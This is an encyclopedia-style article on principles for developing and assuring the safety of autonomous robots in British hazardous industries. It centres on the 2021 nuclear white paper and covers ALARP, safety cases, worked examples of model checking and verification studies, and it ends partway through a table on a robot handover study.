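# Principles for developing and assuring the safety of autonomous systems

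## Autonomous systems, safety cases and how Britain regulates risk

Principles for the development and assurance of autonomous systems are published recommendations on how to build machines that make decisions without a human, and how to show that they are safe enough to use. Since about 2019, regulators, engineering bodies and universities, many of them British, have written several sets of principles for nuclear plants, defence and road vehicles. The central document is *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, a June 2021 white paper by Luckcuck and colleagues on robots that work in dangerous places. University researchers wrote it with staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. The white paper is not binding, but it is useful because Britain has long required whoever runs a risky activity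 to argue, with evidence, that the activity is safe enough.

### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous

The white paper's basic definition of an autonomous system is one that can make decisions without human intervention. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish this from two simpler kinds of machine. An automatic system reacts to inputs in ways its programmers fixed beforehand. An adaptive system continuously adjusts to its surroundings through a feedback controller, which engineers usually describe with differential equations. An autonomous system takes its surroundings into account but chooses what to do based on its own priorities and goals.

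Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The automatic version follows the same path around the room every time. The adaptive version spends longer on the dirtiest area. The autonomous version could do either, or it could choose not to clean at all because someone is asleep or because the house will be empty tomorrow and the job will go faster then.

The distinction between automatic and autonomous systems is less clear than the example suggests. According to the white paper, a thermostat makes no decisions, but Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give an adaptive thermostat as a case of modest autonomy, because they treat autonomy as a scale separate from adaptation. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, dropped the distinction. Its members Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The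 State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, called it "not useful" and said that the group would study any system for which a convincing safety argument is currently hard to make.

The group's test is probably more practical for someone who has to write such an argument, since an employer's general safety duties are the same whichever word applies. The definition still helps to explain where the difficulty comes from. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, says in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that autonomous systems can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, which is why people want them and also why it is hard to be confident in them.

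### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, defines a hazard as something that can cause adverse effects. Its introduction for new inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives water on a staircase and asbestos dust as examples. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm.

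Engineers who analyse software often use "hazard" more narrowly. Diemert and Weber use the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are at their worst. HSE would call a heavy robot next to drums of radioactive waste a hazard. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is the state in which the robot is driving towards a drum and is already too close to stop, and a designer can write a check for that state.

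The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and HSE considers that the two phrases call for the same tests. Their meaning comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing that this sacrifice would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

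This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. There is no formula for the cases in between, but HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis records some rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high. Suppose that a second braking circuit on a robot would avert harm to workers that an analyst values at £20,000. Using a factor of three, the operator should fit the circuit if it costs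 £50,000, but has an argument for leaving it out if it costs £80,000. The operator would need other arguments as well, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP case or as a reason to fall below established good practice.

HSE tells its staff to expect that a risk will sometimes cause harm even after the operator has reduced it to ALARP.

The test may soon become more definite for nuclear sites. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to finalise the changes before the end of the year. It was responding to a taskforce that blamed excessive caution for cost and delay. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late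 by the end of September.

### Goals instead of rules

A law based on what is "reasonably practicable" sets an outcome and lets the organisation responsible choose how to achieve it. This is called goal-setting regulation, and the responsible organisation, such as an employer, an offshore operator or the licensee of a nuclear site, is called the dutyholder. Where a prescriptive rule might require a fence two metres high, a goal-setting law requires the dutyholder to keep people away from the machine as far as is reasonably practicable. A light curtain that cuts the power may do this as well as a fence. HSE thinks this freedom helps innovation but requires both sides to exercise judgement.

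In most cases they need little judgement, because they can compare what the dutyholder does with relevant good practice. This means the standards of control that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. A dutyholder who departs from them must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. The high standards of a few ambitious firms do not count as good practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised them.

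A new technology may have no relevant good practice, and this is largely the case for autonomous robots. In such cases, HSE's approach is to follow whatever existing practice does apply, ask what more could reduce the risk, and then weigh each further measure against its cost from first principles.

### What a safety case is

On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, after workers restarted a pump whose safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the existing regulations for imposing solutions rather than setting objectives. His 1990 report recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. Nuclear and large chemical plants already had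 similar documents, but Piper Alpha made the safety case the usual way to regulate major hazards in Britain.

Diemert and Weber date the modern concept a little later and credit it to Tim Kelly, who worked at the University of York in the late 1990s. The two accounts are compatible because Cullen's inquiry spread the duty to make a case, while Kelly worked out how to set one out as an explicit argument. In the definition Diemert and Weber use, an assurance case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. It can concern any property, such as security or reliability, and an assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

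A small invented example shows the parts. A robot patrols a store of radioactive waste drums at up to 0.5 metres per second. A separate monitor, a simple device that holds a map of the drums, cuts the motors and applies the brakes whenever the robot appears to be within 0.6 metres of one. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the robot by 0.5 metres per second every second. The distance that the robot needs to stop is

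speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.35 metres.

The robot's estimate of its own position may be wrong by 0.1 metres. That makes 0.45 metres in all, which leaves 0.15 to spare.

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is one notation for laying out a safety case. The top claim is that the robot will not strike a drum while it patrols the store. The argument is that a robot which always halts short of a drum cannot strike it, so it is enough to show that the monitor acts in time and that the brakes then stop the robot within the distance left. The first smaller claim is that the monitor triggers a stop at an estimated distance of 0.6 metres. The evidence for it is a mathematical proof about the monitor's program and test records for the position sensor. The second is that the robot halts within 0.35 metres of the trigger, and the evidence is braking trials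 on the store's own floor with the robot fully loaded.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the form that Kelly developed, arranges the same material as a tree. Claims become goals, the line of argument becomes a strategy, and items of evidence become "solutions". GSN also has a symbol for context:

- Goal 1: The robot will not strike a drum while it patrols the store.
  - Context: dry, level floor; drums in the places shown on the map; top speed 0.5 metres per second.
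  - Strategy: argue separately over detection and braking.
    - Goal 2: The monitor triggers a stop at an estimated distance of 0.6 metres from any drum.
      - Solutions: proof of the monitor's program; test records for the position sensor.
    - Goal 3: The robot halts within 0.35 metres of the trigger.
      - Solution: results of the braking trials.

Either notation helps a critic find weak points in the argument, but neither makes it true. Here the weak point is the context, because a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance and someone may have moved a drum from its mapped position. Some engineers instead write the whole argument as an essay, which Diemert and Weber also accept.

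The dutyholder owns the safety case, and the regulator assesses it. In practice these roles have blurred, at least in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose as documents for the dutyholder's own use, and the government has since promised shorter ones.

### Where autonomy strains the scheme

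If the drums in the store do move about, the robot could find them with a camera and a neural network, which learns its behaviour from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Goal 2 would then depend on a new goal, that the network recognises every drum, and evidence for that is much harder to get.

Nobody has fully specified the task of a learned component. In ordinary software, Dstl explains, engineers break a general requirement down into smaller, precise ones, and testing the smallest provides evidence that the software meets the general one. With a learned component, many of the requirements are defined only imprecisely, by the training data. For example, a few thousand pictures of drums replace a definition of a drum. If none of them shows a drum lying on its side, the requirements don't cover that case, and engineers can't find the omission by reading the specification.

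The surroundings are open as well. Diemert and Weber describe a parcel robot that has to detect the edges of pavements. If a city paints some of those edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot may no longer detect them. The usual remedy is to restrict the operating domain (the conditions in which the system may work), for instance to fair weather and a few chosen streets. Diemert and Weber note that a parcel robot would be safest if it were never used, and restricting the domain removes much of the system's usefulness along with some of the uncertainty.

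Stopping is a good response in a drum store, but many systems have no response that is always safe. Dstl points out that a stationary car may be safe in a parking space but unsafe in the middle lane of a motorway. Alexander and colleagues considered a hypothetical medical scanner whose software can order treatment, give the all-clear or request another image. Every wrong choice does some harm, including requesting another image, which seems cautious but delays treatment for a patient who needs it.

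Learned components are also hard to inspect. Luckcuck and colleagues note that the statistical relationships inside them are sometimes too complex to express as rules. A component can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person, and a change of a few pixels might make it classify a red traffic light as green. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually find the fault and fix it. Dstl observes that it can be difficult to know what to change in a learned component, and any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware means testing again.

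Testing alone cannot close the gap. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and the count restarts after each retraining. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is doubtful in an open environment. Alexander and colleagues concluded that for vehicles, especially those with many passengers, statistical techniques were very unlikely to give adequate confidence because of the volume of data required. They looked to mathematical analysis of the networks instead.

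A safety case is still possible. Luckcuck and colleagues even see an advantage in that engineers can examine how a program reaches its decisions, which they could hardly do with the human operator it replaces. Designers can also limit how much safety depends on the learned part. For example, a laser scanner can halt the robot in front of anything solid without having to identify it as a drum. The white paper's main recommendations include simple checks of this sort.

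### Why write principles

The dutyholder has to make the safety case but has very little to draw on for autonomous systems. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote their white paper to supplement the standards for robotics, control systems and safety-critical software, which cover good practice in their own fields but give no guidance on autonomous systems. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's group had started its work with the same lack of guidance. Companies were already testing self-driving cars, a Tesla had crashed in May 2016, and manufacturers were working with regulators to find ways to get their products approved. Dstl adds that weak assurance can lead people to use a system while it is still unsafe or to go without a good one for too long.

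Principles are a first substitute for the missing good practice. They differ from laws, standards and requirements in what they contain and who can enforce them, as the drum store illustrates. The law is the 1974 Act, which obliges the operator to reduce the risk from the robot so far as is reasonably practicable and which a court can enforce. A requirement is a checkable statement about this one robot, such as "it shall halt within 0.35 metres of the trigger". A standard, such as IEC 61508 for industrial control systems, is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published, and it is detailed enough for an assessor to judge whether a product conforms. A principle is general advice that leaves the method to the developer. The white paper's recommendation that autonomous components be "as transparent and verifiable as possible" is typical. It sets no threshold, so two developers could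 both claim to follow it and build very different robots.

Other British safety documents also use the word "principles". ONR's Safety Assessment Principles guide its own inspectors when they assess nuclear safety cases, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for a revised edition. The principles for self-driving vehicles have a stronger legal basis than most, because an Act of Parliament requires them.

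Over time, a standards committee may also turn a principle into detailed clauses, or a regulator may come to treat it as relevant good practice. According to Wangmo's report, ONR's 2026 policy on relevant good practice stresses that this is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe, and lets inspectors draw on sources ranging from approved codes of practice to wider industry and international material. The government's plan leaves dutyholders to identify the good practice that applies to them, including practice from other high-hazard industries. A nuclear operator with an autonomous robot could put the white paper forward as relevant good practice, but would have to persuade ONR that it qualifies.

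## The 2021 white paper on autonomous systems in hazardous environments

Matt Luckcuck, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, computer scientists who study how to verify autonomous software, wrote *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* with Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles of ONR. The white paper came out on 14 June 2021. Fisher and Dennis worked at Manchester. Luckcuck did most of his share at the universities of Liverpool and Manchester, but had moved to Maynooth University in Ireland by the time the paper came out.

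### The RAIN Hub and two workshops

The collaboration grew out of the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, a consortium of universities and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs Britain's fusion research. Barry Lennox, a professor of applied control, led the hub, which received £12 million, according to the University of Manchester's *Manchester leading the way in robotics and AI for nuclear industry* (2017). RAIN was one of four research hubs in a £112 million public programme that aimed to take people out of dangerous workplaces. The programme ran from 2017 to 2022, according to *Robots for a safer world*, a page by UKRI, the national research funder.

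UKRI's grant record, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN)*, puts the cost of dismantling Britain's old nuclear sites at about £3 billion a year, and at £90 billion to £220 billion over 120 years. The National Nuclear Laboratory thought robots and AI could save roughly £11.7 billion of this. Some of RAIN's robots reached real sites. The programme's final evaluation, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), describes two trips into Sellafield's THORP reprocessing plant by CARMA, a floor-surveying robot, which was sent to find a known patch of harmless contamination and map it without a driver.

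The RAIN Hub also set up a working group on safety cases, led by Fisher. Its members knew how to verify software but needed to know what a nuclear regulator would accept, so they held a workshop with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in September 2018. In the slides its staff presented there, *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), ONR supported the work because robots could reduce the risk to workers. But any robot would have to be "demonstrably safe", and ONR considered that a framework for demonstrating this already existed.

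That framework includes a hierarchy of controls. A designer should first try to eliminate a hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to add engineering controls such as barriers. Instructions to staff (the slide's example is "Don't go near the robot!") rank lower, and protective clothing comes last. ONR also expected designers to separate control from protection, so that a failure in one can't affect the other. Its slides progressed from a single controller that both drove a motor and kept it within its limits to separate controllers with their own sensors and brakes. ONR admitted that this separation might be hard to do in a robot.

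At a second workshop, in April 2019, nuclear operators presented four of their own systems. UKAEA's was MASCOT, a pair of remote-controlled arms that maintain the inside of a fusion reactor. The National Nuclear Laboratory and Sellafield each had a laser cutter on a robot arm, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment had an arm inside a glovebox, the sealed container in which staff handle radioactive material. Luckcuck (2020) records in *Workshop Report* that most operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. They relied on interlocks and reinforced walls instead.

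Luckcuck also found that people in the industry believed operators didn't want autonomy and ONR would not readily permit it. Until shortly before the workshop, this belief had apparently stalled even semi-autonomous systems. Developers needed to know how to build a verifiable robot and what evidence would satisfy the regulator. Luckcuck concluded that guidelines on both would help, because relevant good practice was still developing.

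### The seven recommendations

Luckcuck and colleagues write for developers and expect any harm to fall mainly on the workers who use or operate the robot. They summarise their advice in seven recommendations.

1. Assure both the hardware and the software. An autonomous robot consists of both, and a developer who concentrates on the new software may neglect the rest. Radiation can damage metals, the plastic around cables, lubricants and electronics, so the materials have to suit the place where the robot will work.
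2. Include ethical hazards in the hazard assessment. These are sources of psychological, social or environmental harm, such as bias hidden in training data. Like safety hazards, they are harder to correct once they are part of the finished system.
3. Combine several kinds of verification, and use the strongest on the components that matter most to safety. Mathematical proof is precise but may apply only to a simplified model, physical tests are realistic but can't cover every case, and simulation falls in between. Concentrating on the critical components lets a team prove that the robot's main decisions are correct without having to prove the whole system correct.
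4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible. People need to understand why the robot took a decision and to check that it will decide correctly in other circumstances. This makes up for some of what testing misses.
5. Define tasks and missions clearly. A task definition shows users what the robot can and cannot do, and gives engineers requirements to check. A mission definition adds the hazards of the place, which determine, for example, the choice of materials.
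6. Check the robot while it operates as well as beforehand. Any check at the design stage depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and the real surroundings will differ from them. Engineers call the difference the reality gap.
7. Trace every requirement through the design and development into the finished robot. This is how a developer shows a regulator that the tests and proofs concern the things the robot has to do. Luckcuck and colleagues consider it crucial for organisations that must justify using an autonomous system.

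Much of this is ordinary safety engineering. The demand for transparent components probably restricts developers most, because it can rule out the technique that performs best. Luckcuck and colleagues compare choosing a technique to choosing a programming language for safety-critical software, where ease of checking is a good reason to prefer one language.

### Three layers of principles

The recommendations are based on 42 numbered principles in three layers. Fifteen apply to every robot in a hazardous environment, nine more to robots under human control, and another eighteen to autonomous robots. The developer of an autonomous robot should consider all 42.

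The layers match how such machines often develop. A site begins with a remote-controlled robot and gradually hands decisions to software. The principles for every robot therefore deal mostly with the machine and the building. The site may need extra space to store and maintain the robot, anything that leaves the area may carry contamination out, and the design has to include a plan for disposing of the robot. The principles for human-controlled robots add the operator. The robot has to be demonstrably as safe as a trained person doing the same job, and studies have to show that its users are competent and confident with it. The last layer deals with software that takes over the operator's decisions.

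| Subject | Every robot | Human-controlled robots | Autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Use the most robust design methods on the parts most important to safety | Copy the worker's method, or redesign it to suit a robot | State what must be true before and after each task, and what to do if it fails |
| Monitoring | Monitors could compare the robot's behaviour with its requirements | Logs could record how people do the task safely, with their consent | Monitors should enforce limits on unpredictable components |
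| Containment | Software can halt the robot before it reaches a physical barrier | Several safety systems can work in parallel | Existing physical barriers remain as the last defence |
| Failure | People can safely reach the robot or remove it | The design probably needs failsafe states | An operator can take over by remote control |

The wording becomes firmer from one layer to the next. Monitors are optional for robots in general, but Luckcuck and colleagues say developers "should" use them when an autonomous robot contains something unpredictable, such as a learned component.

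### One inspection, step by step

An invented example shows what the principles require in practice. The managers of a site must inspect a contaminated cell, a sealed concrete room where workers once processed spent fuel. An operator outside drives a small tracked robot through the cell to photograph the walls and measure radiation. The site's managers want the robot to do the survey on its own.

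The developer first asks the people who do the job now which parts they would most like to hand over. Luckcuck and colleagues give priority to tasks that harm workers, even where automating them costs more. The developer then studies how the operators do the job safely, since their practice may differ from the written procedure. For example, they may all slow down near a floor drain that the manual doesn't mention. The autonomous version should first copy the operators, and the developer should improve on it only once the copy is acceptably safe. Workers also find it easier to trust a robot that behaves in a familiar way, and to tell when it goes wrong.

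Recordings of the operators' driving would help the developer, but a manager could also use them to identify slow workers. Luckcuck and colleagues want proof that data collection does not become surveillance, and they require informed consent from the people involved. The developer could, for instance, record the robot's path and speed without recording who was driving.

The developer then adds autonomy in stages. At first the software only suggests where to look next, and the operator decides and drives. This tests the developer's model of the task before the software has any physical control. Next the robot might follow a route the operator has chosen, and later choose its own. Each stage adds only a few decisions to verify. Luckcuck noted that starting this way has a weakness, because workers who resist the new system may leave things out when they describe their job.

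For each task, the developer writes down what must be true before it starts (preconditions), what must be true after it ends (postconditions), the procedure, and a fallback. "Scan one wall panel" might look like this:

- Preconditions: the robot is within 0.1 metres of the marked starting point, the link to the operator works, and the battery has at least 33 per cent of its charge.
- Procedure: stop at each of twelve points, take a photograph and a radiation reading, and move on.
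- Postconditions: the robot has stored twelve photographs and twelve readings, and at least 18 per cent of the charge remains.
- Fallback: if the robot loses track of its position, it stops and calls the operator. If the link fails, it returns along its own track to the hatch.

The scan uses up to 15 per cent of the charge, the drive back from the farthest panel uses up to 8, and the developer wants 10 in reserve, for a total of 33 per cent. Written conditions also let engineers check that tasks fit together. If the previous task, "drive to the panel", guarantees only that the robot will end up within 0.2 metres of the starting point, but the scan needs it to be within 0.1, engineers can find the mismatch at a desk instead of in the cell. They must later verify that the finished program respects both the conditions and the procedure.

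The developer next decides where to use machine learning. Luckcuck and colleagues accept opaque statistical techniques only where they are necessary. The robot can navigate with a laser scanner and a map, and a radiation reading is already a number, so neither navigating nor measuring radiation needs a neural network. Recognising corrosion in a photograph probably does, because it is hard to write rules for what corrosion looks like. The developer must then estimate the network's worst-case error rate and check whether small changes in a picture affect its output.

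If the robot moves closer whenever the network reports corrosion, a false report could send it into a pipe. The white paper's remedy is to place a governor, a component that engineers can analyse more easily than the network, between the network and the motors. Here the governor allows the robot to move closer only if the target is inside the permitted area, the laser scanner shows a clear path and the speed stays below a limit. The robot may still waste time on a harmless stain, but the network can't cause a collision on its own. A governor doesn't help with corrosion that the network misses, because there is no command to block, so the site might still want a person to look through the photographs.

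Luckcuck and colleagues want developers to avoid "online learning", where the robot goes on learning during its surveys, unless it is absolutely necessary. They give no reason, but one follows from their principle that someone must assess every modification against the original design and verification records. A robot that learns as it works is constantly modifying itself, so the evidence in its safety case may soon be out of date.

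The operator also keeps the remote controls as a backup, so the communication link is part of the system and the developer has to show that it is adequately safe too. This can be difficult in a cell, because walls thick enough to stop radiation also weaken radio signals, and a cable can catch on debris. The developer must therefore also show that people can remove the robot, or reach it safely, even if it fails completely. Otherwise a breakdown would send workers into the cell, which the robot was meant to prevent.

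Finally, the robot should check that its map still matches the cell. In a real case from the 2019 workshop, heat and other forces can warp the inside of UKAEA's reactor, and a robot that planned its movements from an old model might then hit a wall.

### "Under any circumstance"

Luckcuck and colleagues say users and operators should be allowed near a robot only after someone has shown that it "cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures". The principle appears in the layers for both human-controlled and autonomous robots. Taken literally, it requires zero risk, whereas ALARP allows some risk to remain. One of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's own 2018 slides is headed "ALARP always applies".

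Probably no powered machine could meet the literal standard. A robot that weighs 5 kilograms and moves at 0.2 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 5 × 0.2² = 0.1 joules, about as much as a small apple that has fallen ten centimetres. A bump from it is very unlikely to injure anyone, but its battery could catch fire, and its tracks may be contaminated after a day in the cell. Applying the principle strictly could even increase the total risk. If a site rejected a robot because changing its battery carried a one-in-a-million chance of injury, workers might keep entering the cell themselves and receive a dose of radiation each time.

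The best reply is that the principle is about separating people from robots. The regulator's hierarchy of controls ranks keeping people away from a hazard above warning them about it, and all four operators at the 2019 workshop already kept people away from their robots. Nobody wants workers in a contaminated cell anyway, so separation adds little burden there, and ALARP would usually require it too. On this reading, "under any circumstance" means that the developer should plan for a robot whose software has crashed. Before maintenance, staff should cut the power instead of trusting the robot to stay still.

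The university authors' later summary, *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (2022), supports this reading. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck want developers to demonstrate that they have reduced all identified hazards "as much as is reasonably practicable", which is close to the legal test.

The reply justifies the purpose of the principle but not its wording. Luckcuck's workshop report also mentions complex tasks in which a skilled worker and an autonomous robot would cooperate. If they had to share a workspace, the robot could hardly satisfy the principle as written. A dutyholder with such a robot would do better to make an ALARP argument directly, with separation as the first measure to consider.

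### Verifiable agents or machine learning

Luckcuck and colleagues favour agents for high-level decisions. Agents here are programs made up largely of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the link has failed, return to the hatch". A running agent selects among the rules whose conditions are true. Because the rules are explicit, other software can search them exhaustively for unsafe choices, which is much harder with a neural network. Dennis has developed tools for this kind of search, so the group knew the technique well and perhaps had an interest in recommending it.

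However, the robots that engineers now propose for nuclear sites often depend on learning. A team at the University of York used reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, to train a robotic arm for gloveboxes. A collaboration that includes UKAEA, Sellafield and the University of Manchester funded the work. Dennis herself later worked on a safety case for an imaginary robot that uses a learned image classifier to navigate while surveying a nuclear waste pond. If nearly every useful robot needs some learning, a principle that permits it "only where necessary" rules out very little.

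Fisher and colleagues distinguish low-level decisions, such as classifying an image, from high-level choices about what the robot should do. They concede that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions, but they think it is possible for high-level choices and that developers should treat it as essential there. A robot can therefore use a neural network for vision, an agent for high-level choices, and a governor to catch dangerous mistakes. This approach covers the pond robot fairly well but the York arm less neatly, because the arm's learning shapes the movements themselves. The white paper would still allow such a component to look for solutions within limits that the developer has defined beforehand and a monitor enforces.

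The answer also assumes that verified agents are ready to use, but the safety case for the pond robot suggests that they were not in 2023. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, judged that nobody could yet base a safety claim on the machine-learned parts. They also found the tools for a verified agent too immature for a nuclear site, since the framework they had in mind was academic software that depended on the Java programming language. They were reasonably certain of only one of their two methods, a ring of whiskers around the robot that cuts power to the propellers on contact.

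A guard like this makes the choice between agents and learning less urgent. As long as the safety claim rests on the guard, the developer can use as much learning as they like in the rest of the robot. But the guard can only stop the robot, whereas a more capable system might steer around the obstacle. The preference for verifiable agents matters more when a developer wants to count the robot's own decisions as a safety measure, and it still seems right for that purpose.

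### What happened to the white paper

Lennox (2021) told a nuclear audience three months after publication that the white paper was a "unique collaboration and industry-influencing document". He was not a neutral judge, because he directed the hub that produced it, and it was too early to know whether the paper would influence industry.

In their March 2022 summary, Fisher and colleagues went further than the white paper. They wanted regulators and policymakers to legislate for minimum standards of transparency and verification, and to enforce them in every sector that uses autonomous systems. This would turn advice to developers into a legal duty. The law would also be more prescriptive than Britain's usual goal-setting approach, unless the standards were very general.

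The group presented the white paper at a workshop at Culham Science Centre, UKAEA's site in Oxfordshire, on 16 March 2022. Luckcuck (2022), in *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, called the paper a basis for further consultation. He reduced its seven recommendations to three themes: assess ethical hazards as well, design for verification, and "Your Sector isn't Special". By the third he meant that autonomy brings much the same difficulties to every industry, so industries should deal with them together. He also advised developers to consider how they would explain the system to the regulator.

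The workshop also showed how little experience anyone had of making the full argument. *16th March 2022 at Culham Science Centre*, the Autonomy and Verification research group's page about the event, describes the safety work on two of RAIN's robots. Vega, which worked at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, had a fairly simple safety case because the only significant hazard was contamination of the robot itself. The analysis of A2I2, an underwater robot that the team tested away from any nuclear site, concentrated on a single component. Christopher Anderson therefore presented a template safety case for the hypothetical pond robot, and he and Dennis published the template the following year. They describe it as building on the white paper, and ONR and Sellafield commented on it.

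Fisher and Dennis took the idea of working across sectors further in September 2024, when they helped to run a workshop in Manchester with six regulatory and assurance bodies. The speakers included staff of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority, and people from HSE and ONR also took part. Discussion groups considered inspection robots that work on the ground, in nuclear plants, underwater and in the air. The workshop was part of CRADLE, a research centre for robots in demanding environments. UKRI lists about £3.7 million of public funding for the centre between 2023 and 2028.

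The white paper's influence on regulators is harder to judge. UKRI's record of the RAIN grant lists the paper under "Citation in other policy documents" but does not identify the documents. The clearest use by researchers is the pond robot's safety case, but this is not an independent use, since Dennis worked on both.

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI credited RAIN's verification group with building links to ONR, but in 2023 they found that adoption of such robots remained low across the whole programme. They blamed cautious customers, a lack of skills and regulatory barriers, among other things. They suggested that future programmes bring researchers closer to regulators and users, for example through demonstrations in real conditions and regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and firms work through a proposed use together outside any formal decision.

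## How a robot's decisions are verified

The 2021 white paper recommends that developers prove what they can about a robot's decisions, test the rest in simulation and on the real machine, and keep checking the robot while it works. Physical tests can be dangerous early on, when nobody knows how the robot will behave, so Luckcuck advised developers to rely on code analysis and simulation at that stage.

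### Model checking a small agent

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does. Model checking is the most common one in robotics research, according to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property holds throughout.

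*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a small example, a nuclear inspection robot that patrols four points in a waste store and measures the radiation at each. Its safety controller has three modes. In Patrol the robot drives normally, in Caution it drives more slowly, and in Emergency Retrieval it halts and waits for someone to recover it. The following rules for switching between modes are invented. The controller applies the first rule whose condition is true, and if none is true, it stays in its current mode.

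1. In Patrol, if radiation is high, switch to Caution.
2. In Caution, if radiation is normal, switch to Patrol.
3. In Caution, if the battery is low, switch to Retrieval.

Each state combines a mode, a radiation level (normal or high) and a battery level (charged or low), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The robot starts in Patrol with normal radiation and a charged battery. After each decision, the radiation may rise or fall and the battery may run low, but the battery never recharges.

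The designer wants the robot to halt for retrieval whenever its battery runs low. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time, this is

G (battery low → F retrieval)

where G means "always", F means "eventually" and the arrow means "if … then". This is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never moves in Retrieval mode.

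The rules fail this check. If the battery runs low in Patrol while radiation is normal, no rule applies, and the robot patrols until it dies. Suppose the designer adds a fourth rule, "In Patrol, if the battery is low, switch to Retrieval". That looks sufficient, but the model checker would still report a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the property:

| Step | Mode | Radiation | Battery |
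|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol | normal | charged |
| 2 | Patrol | high | low |
| 3 | Caution | normal | low |
| 4 | Patrol | high | low |

Step 4 is the same state as step 2, so the robot could repeat this loop forever. High radiation sends it to Caution and normal radiation sends it back, and each time the radiation rule comes before the battery rule. A robot that drives past a row of drums with gaps between them might encounter this pattern, and a tester could easily miss it. Putting a single battery rule that applies in every mode at the top of the list fixes this. The robot can then reach ten of the twelve states, and the property holds.

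The search takes much more computation as the model grows. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations, so engineers leave out detail or use statistical model checkers, which only sample the possible paths. Other model checkers attach a probability to each change of state and calculate how likely the property is to hold.

### Three ways of testing a handover

The white paper takes the idea of combining proof with simulation and physical tests from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* by Webster, Western and colleagues (2016; journal version 2020). They studied BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that passes a part to a person as the two assemble a table. Before it lets go, BERT 2 checks that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling on it. The team set two possible targets, a 95 per cent success rate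 for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory.

| Method | First result | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100 runs) | 87.8% (439 of 500 runs) |
| Physical tests | 88% (88 of 100 tests) | not applicable |

The formal model was about 300 lines long. It assumed that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time and that the person always behaved correctly. If a sensor gave a wrong reading, the robot kept taking new ones for up to 100 seconds, so a handover almost never failed.

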